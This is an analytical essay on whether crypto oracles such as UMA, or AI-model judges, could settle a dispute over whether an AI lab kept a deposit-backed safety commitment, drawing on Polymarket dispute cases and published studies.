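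Suppose the calculation has a million steps. The solver and the challenger each record the complete state of the computer after every step. The solver posts fingerprints of ten of these states, 100,000 steps apart, and the challenger names the earliest one that doesn't match their own record. If it is the fourth, the two sides agree about step 300,000 and disagree about step 400,000. The solver then posts ten more fingerprints from that stretch, 10,000 steps apart, and they repeat the process. After six rounds, they have reached a single step where they agree on the state before and disagree on the state after. The blockchain's own computers carry out that step and declare a winner, unless one side has already lost by failing to respond.

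The two labs could use this method to settle whether an agreed filter program blocks a recorded request, or whether Lab A added up its test scores correctly. Both sides would have to start from the same program and input, and the calculation would have to give the same result on every machine, which AI chips do not guarantee.

The question "were the safeguards adequate?" has no such step. As with the jailbreak results for GPT-5.3-Codex, the labs could agree on every figure and still disagree about whether the remaining risk was small enough, and a referee would have no rule for getting a yes or no from those figures. TrueBit also can't resolve a dispute about the input. If Lab B thinks that Lab A forged a log, repeating a calculation on that log won't show whether it was forged.

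### A bribe that costs nothing

Questions that need human judgment have to go to voters, and voters can take bribes. The programmer Andrew Miller thought of an especially cheap way to bribe them, which Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin described in *The P + epsilon Attack* (2015).

Suppose there are 1,001 voters with equal stakes. Each earns 10 dollars for voting with the majority and nothing otherwise. Lab A has broken its promise and wants a "kept" verdict. It puts money into a smart contract that will pay 11 dollars to everyone who votes "kept", but only if "broken" wins. Each voter then faces these payments:

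| | If "broken" wins | If "kept" wins |
|---|---|---|
| Voter chooses "broken" (true) | 10 dollars from the oracle | Nothing |
| Voter chooses "kept" (false) | 11 dollars from Lab A | 10 dollars from the oracle |

The false vote pays more in either column. If every voter reasons this way, "kept" wins and Lab A owes nobody anything. The attack is named after the size of the bribe, the normal payment, P, plus a small extra amount, epsilon. Lab A needs only 5,500 dollars in the contract, because if "broken" wins, at most 500 people can have voted "kept".

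Voters might doubt a person who made the strange promise to pay them only if they failed, but a smart contract makes the promise credible, as DanielVarga (2015), in *[LINK] The P + epsilon Attack (Precommitment in cryptoeconomics)*, noted in a summary of the attack. A commenter there questioned whether the false vote is a dominant strategy, meaning the best choice whatever others do, because that would suggest the game had only one stable outcome. The game does have another. If "broken" is winning by 501 votes to 500, a truthful voter who switched sides would change the result and still earn 10 dollars, so nobody gains by switching. Lab A would then lose the vote and pay out 5,500 dollars. But 1,001 strangers are unlikely to reach that exact split unless they coordinate.

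UMA's secret ballot offers little protection. It hides the votes only until voters reveal them, and a bribe contract can wait and pay afterwards.

UMA relies more on the price of its token. It concedes in its documentation that the 0.1 percent penalties are small, but argues that the token would lose much of its value if voters approved a lie. Voters have to wait a week to withdraw their stake, so they could not sell before the price fell. The prospect of that loss should restrain someone who owns a large share of the tokens. But someone with one token in 10,000 has almost no influence on the result and will lose money if the price falls, however they vote, so they may as well take the bribe. Concentrated ownership therefore makes this attack harder, but Lab A could then try to reach a private deal with a few large holders.

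Buterin proposed a more radical answer called forking, which splits the oracle into two versions whenever voters disagree and lets users decide which to keep. In *The Subjectivity / Exploitability Tradeoff*, Buterin (2015) argues that an attack costs nothing once the attacker is large enough to succeed. As Early Days of Ethereum, a site about the project's history, summarises the argument, a vote of 80 percent for B looks the same within the oracle whether B is true or the 80 percent are lying. People outside the system may be able to tell the difference, which is why the proposal leaves the choice to users.

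Williams and Peterson propose something similar without a split. The oracle pays its reporters before they answer, and whoever asks the next question removes anyone who lied last time from the pool. A liar's tokens stop earning fees and lose value. Unlike a Schelling vote, this doesn't reward people for joining a dishonest majority. It works only while the tokens the liars would lose are worth more than everything they could gain by lying.

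Both remedies depend on outsiders who can recognise a false verdict, which is a weakness for the two labs. People can recognise one about an election, but if UMA or Augur ruled that Lab A had protected its model properly, most users wouldn't know whether to abandon that oracle. A fork would also leave the labs' program with two oracles giving opposite answers, so the labs would have to agree in advance on who chooses between them.

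### Who checks when nobody lies?

An optimistic oracle is safe only if somebody checks the reports. But the better it works, the fewer false reports there are to find, and checkers who find none earn nothing. Teutsch and Reitwießner call this the verifier's dilemma. They first describe it among the computers that run Ethereum, which fall behind in the competition for rewards if they spend time checking one another's work.

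Checking reports on Polymarket earns little. If one report in 500 is false and a successful challenge earns 375 dollars, each check earns 75 cents on average. That wouldn't pay for five minutes of a person's time, though it might pay for an AI system to do the work. Gamblers with money on the result have a better reason to check, and so would Lab B. The voters are a bigger problem, because someone with 1,000 dollars staked loses only one dollar for a wrong vote. They have little reason to spend an evening reading Lab A's safety report when they could follow the prevailing opinion in UMA's online discussion.

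TrueBit pays people for finding errors rather than for checking, because someone could collect a payment for checking without doing any. But a bounty attracts nobody if there are no errors to find, so TrueBit plants some. The solver prepares a right answer and a wrong one, and about once in a thousand tasks a random draw requires them to post the wrong one. Anyone who catches it wins a jackpot. If a careful check costs one dollar, the jackpot has to be at least 1,000 dollars. Teutsch and Reitwießner estimate that this system would add between five and 50 times the cost of the calculation.

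With two claims a year, the labs would see a planted error about once every 500 years. They could plant errors more often, but only someone who already knows the true verdict about a lab can plant a false one. Planting errors in the evidence would be more practical. An inspector could insert a few fake entries into Lab A's logs, showing the filter switched off, and pay reviewers who spot them. This would show whether the reviewers were reading the logs, but not whether the other entries were true.

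Peer prediction, a method from economics, needs no planted errors. It pays a voter for agreeing with another voter about the same claim, minus the agreement expected anyway. Suppose labs kept 95 percent of their promises and a perfect score is worth 100 dollars. A lazy voter who always answers "kept" matches a careful voter on 95 percent of claims. The lazy voter's answer on one claim also matches the careful voter's answer on a different claim 95 percent of the time, so the lazy voter's score is zero. Two careful voters agree every time on the same claim and 90.5 percent of the time on different claims. Each earns 9.50 dollars per claim, and will do the work if a check costs less than that.

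The method needs many similar claims to estimate how much agreement to expect. Voters can also collude to cheat it. If they agree to answer "kept" for every even-numbered claim and "broken" for every odd-numbered one, they always match on the same claim but only half the time on different claims, so each earns 50 dollars without reading anything.

### How much stake would protect 500 million dollars?

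Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *The Oracle Is Not Enough*, work out how much money voters must have at risk before a false verdict stops being profitable. UMA had long followed the principle that corrupting a vote should cost more than it earns. Liu and colleagues turn this into a requirement for each question:

required stake = gain from a false verdict ÷ share of the votes needed to control it

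Lab A gains 500 million dollars from a false "kept" verdict, and UMA's threshold is 65 percent. For attackers to risk as much as Lab A gains, voters must have staked about 769 million dollars in total. The attackers would need 65 percent of that, or 500 million dollars, and would lose it all if someone proved that they had lied.

UMA's stake is far smaller. Liu and colleagues found that on some dates it couldn't protect a market with 5 million dollars at risk, which means all the staked tokens together were worth less than about 7.7 million dollars. The two-lab agreement would need 100 times as much for Lab A alone.

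The required stake could be higher still. Williams and Peterson warn that side bets add to the gain from a lie. If gamblers stood to gain another 100 million dollars from a false verdict about Lab A, the required stake would rise to about 923 million. Lab A might also get its money back without winning the vote. UMA carries an undecided vote over to the next round, and when the current system launched, voters could delete a question after four such delays. If the labs' program returns the deposit when no report arrives, Lab A only has to keep "broken" below 65 percent. That takes just over 35 percent of the stake, so the required stake becomes 1.43 billion dollars even without side bets.

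Voters can use the same tokens to back several verdicts, within limits. Liu and colleagues prove that no group of voters can profit from corrupting any combination of verdicts if each verdict has its required stake and no voter's share of the combined requirements exceeds the tokens that voter has available. To protect the verdicts on both labs at once, the voters would need about $1.54 billion between them.

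The proof assumes that liars lose their stake. A vote alone cannot ensure this, because a dishonest majority would never vote to punish itself. Liu and colleagues therefore add a second-tier review by a trusted body, which examines a vote only if someone appeals and puts up a bond. If the reviewers find the vote wrong, they take the stake of everyone who supported it and use the money to compensate the people the vote harmed. The proof assumes that someone appeals every corrupt verdict and that the reviewers always judge correctly.

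The review doesn't reverse the verdict. If voters wrongly reported that Lab A broke its promise, the lab would lose its deposit and receive compensation from the voters' stake. If they wrongly reported that it kept its promise, Lab A would keep the 500 million dollars and the voters would be penalized. Liu and colleagues arrange it this way so that traders can collect their winnings quickly. The two labs will already have gone a year without their money, so they could have the program wait for the review to finish before paying anyone. A corrupt vote would then gain Lab A nothing as long as someone appealed, and the voters would need much less stake. But the labs would be trusting the reviewers instead of the voters to decide the final verdict.

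Liu and colleagues tested their design in a simulation of 3,029 Polymarket markets that people had challenged before June 2026. They compared the money at risk in each market with UMA's stake at the time. In 24 of the markets, even the whole stake was too small for the money at risk. For the rest, they calculated how much the oracle would have to pay voters to check the evidence, which is another answer to the verifier's dilemma. In 99 percent of them, 120 dollars was enough if a check took a person about five minutes, and 480 dollars if it took 20 minutes. The cost is low because a few large token holders can often provide all the stake a market needs.

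Liu and colleagues suggest sending a question straight to the trusted reviewers when its market is too large for the voters' stake. The market on Lab A would almost certainly be too large.

### When the voters cannot see the evidence

Liu and colleagues assume that any voter who checks a claim will learn the right answer from public evidence. They also exclude ambiguous questions, where it makes no sense to punish people for a wrong answer, so their proof would not have covered the dispute over what OpenAI's framework meant.

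A promise about safeguards can fail the first assumption even when its wording is clear. Suppose Lab A launches its model with the filter switched off and publishes a safety report stating that every safeguard is active. Conscientious voters read the report, find nothing to contradict it and vote "kept", so Lab A's false statement becomes the Schelling point. This requires no bribery, and larger stakes would not prevent it, because the voters believe they are telling the truth.

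A second-tier reviewer with access to Lab A's servers might discover the lie and take the voters' stake, even though the voters had no way to detect the lie themselves. People who could lose 500 million dollars for trusting a public document would demand an enormous fee to take part, or more likely refuse.

The designers of these oracles generally accept this limit. UMA offers to verify real-world events only when there is public, credible evidence that voters can check. Williams and Peterson count an answer as true only if it is common knowledge when someone asks the question. If it is correct but not widely known, their oracle should return "invalid". Astraea lets voters answer "unknown" when someone has withheld the data, and does not penalise anyone who was assigned such a claim. The labs' program would still need a rule for what to do with the money when the oracle gives no verdict.

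Lab A could publish its records, but a full description of how it protects the model would help a thief. It could instead show the records in confidence to a few voters, though it would want to know who they were, and the process would then be more like a panel of vetted experts than an open vote.

The labs could also change the question to "Did the inspector whom both labs appointed sign a statement that Lab A kept its promise?" Anyone could check that, but the inspector would decide whether Lab A had kept its promise. A smart contract can verify a digital signature, so the labs wouldn't need voters for this question. They could still use voters for facts that anyone can observe, such as whether Lab A opened its model to the public in March or published its safety report on time.

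## How have these oracles ruled when the facts were disputed?

The Polymarket disputes settled through UMA are the largest real test so far of voting on contested facts. Bloomberg counted nearly 2,000 disputed contracts in a year, according to Outlook Money's *How Nine Crypto Wallets Influence Billion-Dollar Polymarket Disputes*. About 230 of them came in April 2026, up from 79 in a single month six months earlier. Trading on those 230 contracts totaled more than a billion dollars.

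Four large disputes show how the voters behave. The sums given for each are trading volumes, which count a share again each time someone resells it, so the amount at stake in each verdict was smaller.

### A missing deal and a doubtful suit

In March 2025, traders were betting on whether Ukraine would agree to a minerals deal with the United States before April, in a market with about $7 million of trading. News coverage made it clear that no qualifying agreement existed, but someone reported "Yes" too early, and voters upheld that report after someone else challenged it. Liu and colleagues use this as their main example of a settlement failure. Jakobson, in *Polymarket’s $7M Ukraine Mineral Deal Debacle Traced to Oracle Whale*, blames a large holder of UMA tokens.

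Ambiguous wording doesn't explain this result. Liu and colleagues describe how someone could profit from a plainly false verdict. Once the true answer is almost certain, shares in the wrong answer cost almost nothing. A million of them at two cents each would cost 20,000 dollars and pay a million dollars if the voters could be persuaded to choose that answer. Whether or not anyone did this with the mineral deal, the voters reached the wrong verdict despite the public evidence, and UMA had no higher body to correct them.

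The next big dispute was about what counts as a suit. Traders bet on whether Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, would wear one before July 2025, and trading reached 242 million dollars, according to The Defiant's *Polymarket Controversy Heats Up After the Zelenskyy Suit Market Resolves*. An initial "Yes" on 1 July was challenged, and after nine days of disputes the answer became "No". Everyone could see what Zelensky had worn. A menswear expert told Wired that the outfit met the technical definition of a suit, but that most people would not think of it as one.

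Some losing bettors accused large token holders of manipulating the vote, but The Defiant found no proof of that. Voters who wanted to match one another may simply have followed an obvious precedent, since UMA had ruled in May that a similar outfit was not a suit. "No" was a defensible answer, though a trader who relied on the dictionary had reason to feel cheated.

More than 57 percent of the trading happened in the last six days, after the market should have settled. By then there was nothing left to learn about the outfit, so traders were betting on how UMA's voters would rule.

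### Strategy's bitcoin sale

The case that matters most for safety commitments concerns Strategy (formerly MicroStrategy), a company that holds a large reserve of bitcoin. Traders bet on whether it would sell any of it by 31 May 2026. On 1 June, Strategy filed an 8-K, the form American listed companies use to report important events. The filing disclosed that the company had sold 32 bitcoins between 26 and 31 May for about 2.5 million dollars, an average of 77,135 dollars each. It was the company's first sale since 2022. The Defiant's *$60M Polymarket Dispute Over Strategy's May Bitcoin Sale Puts UMA's Token-Voting Oracle* (2026) reports more than 60 million dollars in trading on this market.

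The dispute was over whether the sale counted, because the public learned of it a day after the deadline. Nobody seriously disputed the sale itself or its dates. Two successive reports of "No" were challenged, and the question went to a vote.

The traders who had bet on "Yes" argued that the question was about when the company sold, not when it filed the form. Polymarket disagreed, writing in a notice to voters that neither the company, nor blockchain records, nor credible news reports had confirmed a sale before the deadline, and that "Confirmation achieved outside of the market's timeframe does not qualify." Voting ended on 3 June, with 98.6 percent of the vote for "No".

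Polymarket had also offered the same bet with deadlines of 30 June and 31 December, and both markets had already settled as "Yes" without a dispute. Traders who bet that Strategy would sell by the end of June therefore won because of a sale in May, even though traders who bet that it would sell in May lost.

The ordinary meaning of "sells by 31 May" concerns the date of the sale. A company that sells on the last day of the month will rarely announce it before midnight, so on Polymarket's reading a sale on that day would almost never count. The practical case for the verdict is that a market has to close at some point, because winners could never safely collect their money if new evidence might arrive years later. But that is a reason to set a separate deadline for evidence.

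A margin of 98.6 percent is remarkable for such an arguable question. The likeliest explanation is that UMA pays voters for agreeing with one another, and each voter could tell from Polymarket's notice how the others would probably vote. *Polymarket's Most Contentious Debates Are Being Decided by Anonymous Crypto Votes* (Devor, 2026) describes an earlier dispute that supports this explanation, over a 12 million dollar market on whether Donald Trump would talk to the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, in March 2026. Trump told reporters that he had, but Chinese state media never confirmed a conversation. A voter with roughly a tenth of the votes announced a "Yes" in UMA's online discussion, and the market's estimate of "Yes" rose as high as 96.5 percent. After Polymarket announced that there was no consensus of credible reporting, dozens of voters switched and the market settled as "No".

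Polymarket cannot overrule a vote, but it may be able to get the same result by clarifying the question during voting. The two labs would have to watch for this too, because whoever has the authority to clarify their resolution rule during a dispute could have more influence over the $500 million than all the voters combined.

### When a breach comes to light late

Suppose Lab A releases its model in the eleventh month with the filter switched off, and its safety report states that every safeguard is active. An engineer who knows better eventually tells the oracle. Under the agreement, the oracle must report within sixty days of the end of the twelve months. What happens to the deposit depends on when the engineer speaks and which reading of the rule applies:

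| When the engineer comes forward | If only the date of the release matters | If the proof must also appear within the twelve months |
|---|---|---|
| In the eleventh month | Lab A loses the deposit | Lab A loses the deposit |
| A week after the twelve months end | Lab A loses the deposit | Lab A gets the deposit back |
| Four months after they end | The program has already returned the deposit | The program has already returned the deposit |

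The middle row is the Strategy case. The breach happened in time, the proof is good, and the oracle has not reported yet, but the lab still gets its money back.

Control over timing would also be a much bigger problem with a lab than it was for Strategy's traders. Strategy published the proof itself, one day late. Lab A would hold nearly all the evidence of its own breach, and under a rule like Polymarket's, it would have 500 million dollars at stake in keeping that evidence quiet until the year was over. Staff who know about the breach may also take months to come forward.

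The labs can avoid the problem in the middle row by setting separate dates for the conduct, the evidence and the payment. For example, the rule might cover any release within the twelve months, allow evidence for another year, and return the money only after that. The problem in the last row is harder to avoid, because some breaches will still be undiscovered whenever the money is returned.

Waiting also costs the labs another year's interest. They could save most of it by holding back only 100 million dollars each, but then Lab A would lose no more from a breach discovered in the second year than the 100 million it was assumed to gain by cheating. That would do little to deter a lab confident it could hide a breach for fourteen months.

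### The lawsuit

Two traders who had bet on "Yes", William Wood and Thomas Bush, sued Polymarket on 3 July for breach of contract and deceptive practices in the New York Supreme Court, which despite its name is a trial court. According to The Block's *Two traders sue Polymarket over disputed resolution of Strategy bitcoin sale market* (2026), they argue that the market's rules named information from Strategy as the main source, that the 8-K was such information, and that Polymarket later added the requirement of confirmation by the deadline.

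The Defiant's *Traders Sue Polymarket, CEO Coplan Over Strategy Market Decision* (2026) lists the defendants as the two companies behind Polymarket, its chief executive, Shayne Coplan, and its marketing chief. The traders want the dollar per share they say they won, plus further damages and an injunction. Polymarket had not responded publicly when the report appeared.

They sued Polymarket rather than the people who voted "No", because UMA's voters are mostly anonymous, while Polymarket can be identified and has money. A lab that lost its deposit through a token vote would probably also sue someone it could identify, such as its rival or whoever had drafted or clarified the rule. To keep such a dispute out of court, the labs would have to agree in advance on an arbitrator whose decision was final.

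### A "permanent" peace with Iran

Two weeks after the Strategy vote, UMA's voters had to decide whether the United States and Iran had made peace. Traders had bet on whether the two countries would reach a permanent deal by various dates. Trading had passed $345 million when the dispute began on 15 June, according to Bloomberg Law's *Polymarket Traders Clash Over $345 Million Iran Peace Market* (2026). Dina (2026) points out in *Polymarket's $345 million Iran peace bet is stuck because nobody can agree* that trading continued during the vote, and it eventually reached $479 million. The market with the 15 June deadline accounted for $177 million.

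The previous weekend, the two governments had announced a memorandum of understanding. The market's rules required a clear signal of a "lasting end to hostilities" and excluded explicitly temporary agreements. Both sides of the dispute could quote the memorandum, which declared an "immediate and permanent" end to military operations but also committed the two countries to negotiate a final agreement within 60 days.

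The date was a second problem. Ynet's *Bettors threaten lawsuit over Polymarket’s Iran deal ruling* explains that the 15 June market required either an official signature or public announcements from both governments that they had signed. The formal signing took place on 17 June. Supporters of "Yes" cited two earlier statements, one that Trump wrote on 14 June saying the deal was complete and one from Iran's Supreme National Security Council confirming that the two countries had finalised the memorandum. Omer Aganihu, who lost about 2,300 dollars betting on the market, replied that the American government never officially announced a signature and that Iran took back its own statement before the deadline.

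On 17 June, with the vote still open, more than 99 percent of the voting power was behind "Yes", according to The Block's *Trump comments fuel dispute over Polymarket's $120 million 'permanent' Iran peace deal* (2026). That day, Trump told reporters that the United States would go back to bombing if he didn't like the memorandum, but "Yes" still won. Some of the losers have threatened to sue.

A reasonable person could have read "permanent" either way, but the objection about the signature seems stronger. The ruling also fits poorly with the Strategy verdict. In early June, the voters rejected a sale because the proof came a day late, even though the sale itself had happened before the deadline. In mid-June, they accepted a deal that was formally signed two days late.

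The voters may have decided both cases by what the public had heard when the deadline passed, which would reconcile the two verdicts. The public had not heard of a sale by 31 May, but it had heard of a peace deal by 15 June. This standard may be tolerable for news events, but it would be a bad way to judge an AI lab, because the lab writes most of what the public hears about its safeguards.

### Who the voters are

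Blockchain records are public, so reporters have been able to study the voters even without knowing their names. For the Wall Street Journal, Osipovich and Kessler (2026), in *The mysterious crypto judges who settle Polymarket disputes*, looked at a year in which more than 1,150 bets had triggered disputes by the middle of May. Chepkova (2026), in *Polymarket’s Arbitration Model Faces Conflict-of-Interest Questions*, summarises the newspaper's main findings:

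- At least 60 percent of active UMA voters had direct links to Polymarket accounts.
- In about one dispute in five, at least one voter had money riding on the outcome.
- In most disputes, the ten largest wallets held more than half of the voting power.

Devor, writing for Barron's, randomly sampled 50 markets that UMA votes had settled over four months and used an AI coding tool to search the blockchain data. In 36 of them, some voters had active bets on the market they were judging, and all of those voters voted in favor of their own bets.

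The two newspapers reported very different figures for conflicts of interest, roughly 20 percent and 72 percent. They examined different sets of disputes and may have used different standards for linking a voter to a bet. Both figures may be too low, since a voter can hide a bet by placing it from a separate wallet.

The perfect match between votes and bets is weaker evidence of self-interested voting than it seems, because someone who honestly believes the answer is "Yes" will tend to both bet on it and vote for it. The figure can't show whether the belief or the bet came first, or whether anyone voted against their own view of the facts. To find that out, a researcher would need cases where the evidence contradicted a voter's bet.

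A few wallets hold much of the voting power. Bloomberg found that nine wallets controlled half of it, according to CryptoRank's *Nine Wallets Hold Decisive Power Over Polymarket Dispute Outcomes, Report Finds*. Aganihu found that in the Iran vote, which had 565 voters, seven wallets held 50.3 percent of the voting power and all seven voted "Yes". At least three wallets had also bet on "Yes". CTech's *Was the Iran deal real?* quotes his conclusion that seven participants had effectively decided the matter.

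That goes too far. If more than 99 percent of the votes were for "Yes", nearly everyone outside the seven also voted that way, and the seven could not have reached UMA's 65 percent threshold alone. They might still have influenced the other voters, as the Trump–Xi voter apparently influenced traders. Half the votes is also more than enough for a group to block any verdict it dislikes.

The tokens are also cheap compared with the sums they protect. In May 2026, Devor put the market value of all UMA tokens at roughly 46 million dollars, about half what it had been during the suit dispute. The May figure is less than a tenth of Lab A's deposit. A lab that tried to buy most of the tokens would drive up the price, but it could pay several times the going rate and still profit if the purchase saved it 500 million dollars.

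### The case for the defence

Polymarket told Devor that only 0.21 percent of its markets had gone to a UMA vote in the previous twelve months. Many of the disputes are also routine. In more than half of the challenges Liu and colleagues studied, someone had reported a result before the market's specified time. A vote can correct such a mistake without Polymarket's intervention.

In 2025, UMA's co-founder, Hart Lambur, denied there was any evidence of manipulation. He told Barron's that votes by people with bets had not changed any outcome and were "meaningless to the final resolution". Polymarket argues that the penalty for a wrong answer discourages voters from denying a verifiable fact, whatever bets they hold. But the penalty is only 0.1 percent of a voter's stake, so the gain from a modest bet could easily exceed it.

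A voter known as Scout gave a blunter defence of voting on markets where he had bets, which he admitted doing regularly. UMA.rocks, a group of UMA voters, had removed him over allegations of market manipulation. He told the Journal that the alternative was "morons with no conflict of interest". He has a point, because people with money on a question are the most likely to read the evidence, and an oracle that excluded them would have to pay somebody else to do it.

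The 0.21 percent figure is less reassuring for the labs, because it is low partly due to the many Polymarket bets whose answers nobody would bother to contest, such as the score of a match. A claim that Lab A broke its promise would almost certainly be disputed, so how well UMA handles disputes matters more than how rare they are. None of these studies measured how often the voters decide disputes wrongly, which would require an independent set of correct answers. Premature reports are not always harmless either, since the mineral deal dispute began with one. In at least one other case, Polymarket refunded traders after announcing that UMA had got the answer wrong.

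### What changed in 2026

UMA has been giving administrators more control over the oracle. The security firm OpenZeppelin (2026) spent a week in July reviewing the software that connects UMA to Protocol V2, the new version of Polymarket's contracts. This software uses UMA's "managed oracle", where reports and challenges work as before, but administrators can limit who submits reports and set the bond and the length of the challenge window for each question. UMA's own team opens the questions, and only an approved account can make a result final.

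These changes should reduce premature reports, but they move the system partway from an open vote to a service run by people users have to trust. OpenZeppelin assumed that every administrator was honest and competent, and did not count flaws that depended on a malicious administrator.

The software also keeps a permanent history of clarifications to a market's rules. That would give a court or an arbitrator a record of who changed what and when, which might have helped in the Strategy case. But it doesn't prevent late clarifications, and OpenZeppelin's review assumes that voters will take an updated rule into account immediately.

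The software sets no limit on how long a question can stay open, so if UMA's process fails to produce a usable answer, a market could remain unsettled indefinitely unless a trusted administrator acts. Polymarket has its own procedure for an administrator or arbitrator to settle a market, and the labs would need something similar.

The changes do not affect the voters themselves. CryptoRank reports that Risk Labs, which develops UMA, had paused its promised reforms to UMA's governance. In early December, Polymarket was still sending disputes to a final review. EconoTimes' *Polymarket Puts Bitcoin (BTC) Contract on Satoshi Wallets Into Final Review* (2026) describes a dispute about wallets thought to belong to bitcoin's inventor, in which traders had challenged two reports of "Yes".

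Polymarket's newer American platform doesn't use UMA. Its main competitor, Kalshi, tries to prevent disputes by drafting its contracts carefully, and itself decides any that arise under rules it files with a federal regulator.

### Which problems would follow the two labs

Some of these problems are specific to betting markets. Polymarket runs thousands of markets for strangers who had no part in writing the rules, while the two labs would have one agreement that their lawyers had negotiated for weeks. The labs could restrict reporting to named people, which would stop premature reports from people seeking a small reward. Nobody would be trading shares in the verdict during the vote unless a betting site opened a market on it.

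Even carefully drafted agreements would contain vague words. By December 2025, traders had bet more than $59 million on whether the prediction market Polymarket would launch its American platform by the end of the year. Bloomberg's *Polymarket is struggling with a $59 million bet about itself* (2025) reports that the question had no simple answer. "Did Lab A release the model?" would be similarly hard to settle if a few customers got access first.

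Conflicts of interest could be worse for the labs than for gamblers. A large betting market usually has money on both sides, so a voter who profits from "Yes" may face another who profits from "No". Lab A would have 500 million dollars at stake on a single answer. Lab B would want the opposite answer, but would have much less reason to spend heavily on votes if the forfeited money went to a neutral fund. The labs could forbid each other to vote, but they could not enforce this among anonymous wallets, so they would have to choose voters whose names they knew.

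Replacing the voters with a data feed would remove their conflicts of interest, but the parties could still manipulate whatever the feed measures. A Stanford study examined about 16,000 Polymarket contracts on bitcoin's price over five minutes, which settle automatically from a price feed. CryptoNexa's *Stanford study pins Polymarket bitcoin settlement manipulation on contract design* (2026) reports that some traders moved the price itself, shifting about 1.28 million dollars. If the labs' program read a test score directly, Lab A could train the model to score just below "High" without bribing anyone.

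## Can AI models judge whether a commitment was kept?

UMA's voters may have bets on the verdict, and they can't see a lab's private records. Several researchers have suggested using an AI model instead, since it has no bets and could read confidential records without anyone publishing them. The model would receive the resolution rule and the evidence, then answer "kept" or "broken", and the program would act on that answer.

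*Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) proposes using AI to check the work that AI agents do for one another. A smart contract can't assess the quality of a financial report, so an "AI judge" would compare the report with the contract's requirements and return a pass or a fail. Before taking on a high-stakes task, an agent would also put up a bond, which it would lose if an independent AI overseer found that it had acted maliciously or negligently. The two-lab agreement is close to this, with companies in place of agents. Tomašev and colleagues add that AI judges should come from independent bodies, pass strict performance assessments and be protected against manipulation. All three conditions are harder to meet when the company being judged develops AI models itself.

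### Choosing the judge in advance

In *How AI judges can scale prediction markets*, published by the blockchain investor a16z crypto, Stanford political economist Andrew Hall proposes using AI models to settle prediction markets. Whoever creates a market would specify the exact version of the model, its prompt and the sources it may consult, and record these on a blockchain so that traders can inspect them before they bet. Hall accepts that the model will make mistakes, but argues that it only has to be predictable, because traders can factor its quirks into the price.

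Before they sign, the two labs could use that predictability by running the judge on invented cases, such as a launch to twelve customers or a filter that fails for an hour, and rewriting the rule if they dislike the answers.

Even a fixed model is not perfectly predictable. Bankless' *The Missing Layer in AI-Resolved Prediction Markets* objects that language models aren't designed to give the same answer twice. The labs could run the judge several times and take the most common answer, which would reduce random variation but wouldn't correct a mistake the model makes every time.

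### A judge that can keep secrets

The strongest argument for an AI judge is that it could examine evidence that a crowd of voters can't. *Trusted Machine Learning Models Unlock Private Inference* (Shumailov, Ramage and colleagues, 2025) describes a regulator who wants to know whether a business stores customers' data safely, when the business doesn't want to reveal its code. The two agree on a model, a prompt and a list of permitted answers, in this case "YES" and "NO". The model reads the code and the database without being able to change either, gives its answer and keeps no memory of what it read.

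Lab A could let an AI model read its test records, launch approvals and filter logs, and Lab B would see only the model's one-word verdict on whether Lab A kept its commitment. The labs could also use a model as a mediator before signing. Each lab would confidentially tell the model which terms it could accept, and the model would report only whether a deal was possible.

In *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations*, Duddu and He (2026) built a working prototype that runs language models in attested hardware. A model's answers can still reveal secrets, so they trained the models to resist questions designed to extract them and added a monitor that rewrites answers that reveal too much. The models' performance on other tasks fell by less than six percentage points. The study did not cover attacks that infer secrets from a chip's timing or power use.

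None of this guarantees that the model's answer is correct. Shumailov and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantees are weaker than those of cryptography, because they depend on the model being good at the task. They asked Gemini 1.5 Flash, a small Google model from 2024, to check solutions to a puzzle in which connected points must have different colours. It was right only 35 percent of the time, but it did better at writing a program to do the check. Newer models are much more capable, but ordinary software should still count how many requests bypassed Lab A's filter, and the model should judge whether an exemption in the agreement covers them.

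A one-word verdict protects Lab A's secrets, but a company that had just lost 500 million dollars would want to know why. The labs could have the model send its full reasoning to an arbitrator bound to keep it confidential.

### Matching UMA's verdicts

*Can LLMs Help Decentralized Dispute Arbitration?* (Wen, Zhou and Huang, 2026) tested five models on 259 Polymarket markets that users had disputed and UMA had since settled. For each market, the models searched the web, applied the market's rules and gave an answer. The researchers repeated this three times and took the majority answer.

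| Model | Agreed with UMA's verdict | Gave the same answer all three times |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 89.58 percent | 87.64 percent |
| Qwen Max | 89.19 percent | 96.14 percent |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 88.03 percent | 95.75 percent |
| GPT-4o | 78.38 percent | 64.09 percent |
| GPT-4o Search Preview | 71.43 percent | 86.10 percent |

The middle column measures agreement with UMA, not accuracy. UMA's voters got the Ukrainian minerals deal wrong, so a model that correctly answered "No" would lose a mark. Oxford Law Blogs (2026) doubts that voters in systems like UMA and Kleros will generally settle on the correct or fair answer, since people often disagree about what is fair.

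The test has other weaknesses. Wen and colleagues told the models to use only information from before each verdict, but nothing else stopped them from reading news reports about how UMA had ruled. Wen and colleagues also don't report how many of the 259 markets ended in "No", so we can't tell how well a judge that always answered "No" would have scored.

In a second test, the researchers gave models only the text of a market's rules and asked whether the market would end up in dispute. The best model was right 57 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. The researchers conclude that disputes come mostly from events and conflicting reports, and much less from the wording. The two labs therefore shouldn't assume that a model reading their draft could warn them of every future dispute.

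### Three judges and 1,189 questions

Kota tested models on more ordinary questions from Kalshi, using Kalshi's own rulings as the correct answers. The models were DeepSeek V3, Llama 3.3 70B and an OpenAI model, named as GPT-5 nano in the description of the method and GPT-4o in the results. For each question, all three received the same set of up to ten sources, and each model gave an answer with a confidence score.

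Each model alone was right between 81 and 82.5 percent of the time. A majority vote was right 82.93 percent of the time, and giving more weight to confident answers raised that to 83.43 percent. A majority vote would have been right about 91 percent of the time if the models had made their mistakes independently, but they tended to fail on the same questions. When DeepSeek was wrong, Llama was also wrong 77 percent of the time.

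Kota also had the models debate, with each reading the other two's answers and reasons before answering again. Accuracy fell to about 76 percent. Kota attributes the drop to confident but mistaken models talking others out of correct answers, but the figures don't support this very well. Only 88 of 3,567 answers changed during the debate, 45 for the worse and 43 for the better, yet the debating group got about 80 fewer questions right than the majority vote. Even where all three models agreed before debating, they were right only 80 percent of the time, compared with 88 percent in the run without debate. Something else must have differed between the two runs, so we can learn little from the experiment about whether debate helps.

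Agreement between the judges turned out to be a good guide to when they were right:

| How the three models answered | Number of questions | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| All agreed, with high average confidence | 563 | 97.87 percent |
| All agreed, with lower confidence | 415 | 75.42 percent |
| Two against one | 211 | 57.82 percent |

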